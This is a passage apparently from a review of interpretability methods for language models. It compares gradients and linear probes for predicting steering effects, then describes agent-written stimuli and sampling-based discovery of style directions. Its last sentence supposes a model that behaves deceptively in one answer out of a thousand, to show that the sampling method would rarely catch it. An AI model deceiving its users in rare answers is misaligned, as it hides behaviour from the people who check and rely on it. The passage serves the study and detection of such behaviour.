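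The systematic comparison used ablations of single latents that had some effect. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe was right in only 17% to 35%. Much of this low score came from the scoring method. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for a latent that was active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the size of the effects.

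The probe can greatly overstate a latent's effect. When the team steered along selected latents, the gradient's estimate of the effect was typically only 3% to 5% of what the probe implied. Gradients describe small changes, so their estimates are less reliable when steering is strong. When the team steered at a strength equal to each latent's highest observed activity, gradients still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all latents. At five times that strength, most of the predictions were off by more than half the actual effect.

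Latents chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by difference in means in most combinations. This supports what Arad and colleagues found with their output scores for steering, and suggests using contrasted texts to shortlist latents, then gradients to choose among them.

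A gradient needs a specific output to measure, though, such as the probability of the word "Turkish". "Acts desperately" isn't a single word with a probability, so a researcher has to find a measurable stand-in or run the steering experiment, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. In their preference test, association predicted the effect of steering well. This is compatible with the proof, which only rules out knowing in advance, from the associations, that they would do so.

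### Letting a model supply the stimuli

The most obvious limit of starting from stimuli is that researchers have to think of the concept first. An emotion with no word on the list of 171 gets no vector, and Peng and colleagues argue for using SAEs on unknown concepts because of this kind of gap. While looking for hidden emotions, however, Sofroniew and colleagues unexpectedly found a direction for a character who shows one emotion in a situation that calls for another, such as staying outwardly calm when anger would be natural. Two methods from 2026 try to make the search depend less on what researchers think to look for.

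*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* uses an AI agent to write the stimuli. A user asks in ordinary language for, say, latents for Spanish, and the agent writes groups of prompts and runs them through Gemma 2. It then tests every latent for a difference between the groups, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and a minimum effect size. Another model reviews the latents that pass and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.

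The first stage is deliberately permissive, but such a low survival rate also shows that a significant difference is weak evidence of what a latent means. The remaining latents were more active on prompts from their category than on random ones. That is an easy test, because few random prompts closely resemble the category without belonging to it. In a search for latents related to explosives, the system did better when it compared dangerous requests with matched harmless ones. The agent saves a lot of work, but the user still has to choose the subject of the search.

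Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, find directions in a model's activations without starting from a named concept or using an SAE. They have the model answer one prompt 30 times, with enough randomness that the answers differ, and average the activations over each answer. They then use principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the 30 averages vary most. To label a direction by its effect on the output, they steer the model both ways along it and ask another model how the resulting texts differ.

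To judge the results, they asked eight people which aspects of style they would like to control for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched something that people had asked for, such as formality or sarcasm. Running the same analysis on embeddings of the answers' text, without looking inside the model, gave only 38.4%, because it mostly picked up length and shared vocabulary. This is the kind of control that Barenholtz recommends, and here the activations clearly add something. (A loose measure of similarity between phrases decided what counted as a match, so the exact percentages would change with a stricter one.)

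The method worked much less well on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of directions matched. That model's answers varied mainly in structure, which obscured the differences in style. The method also finds only what varies within a small sample. If a model behaves deceptively in one answer out of a thousand, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the 30 answers will be deceptive.
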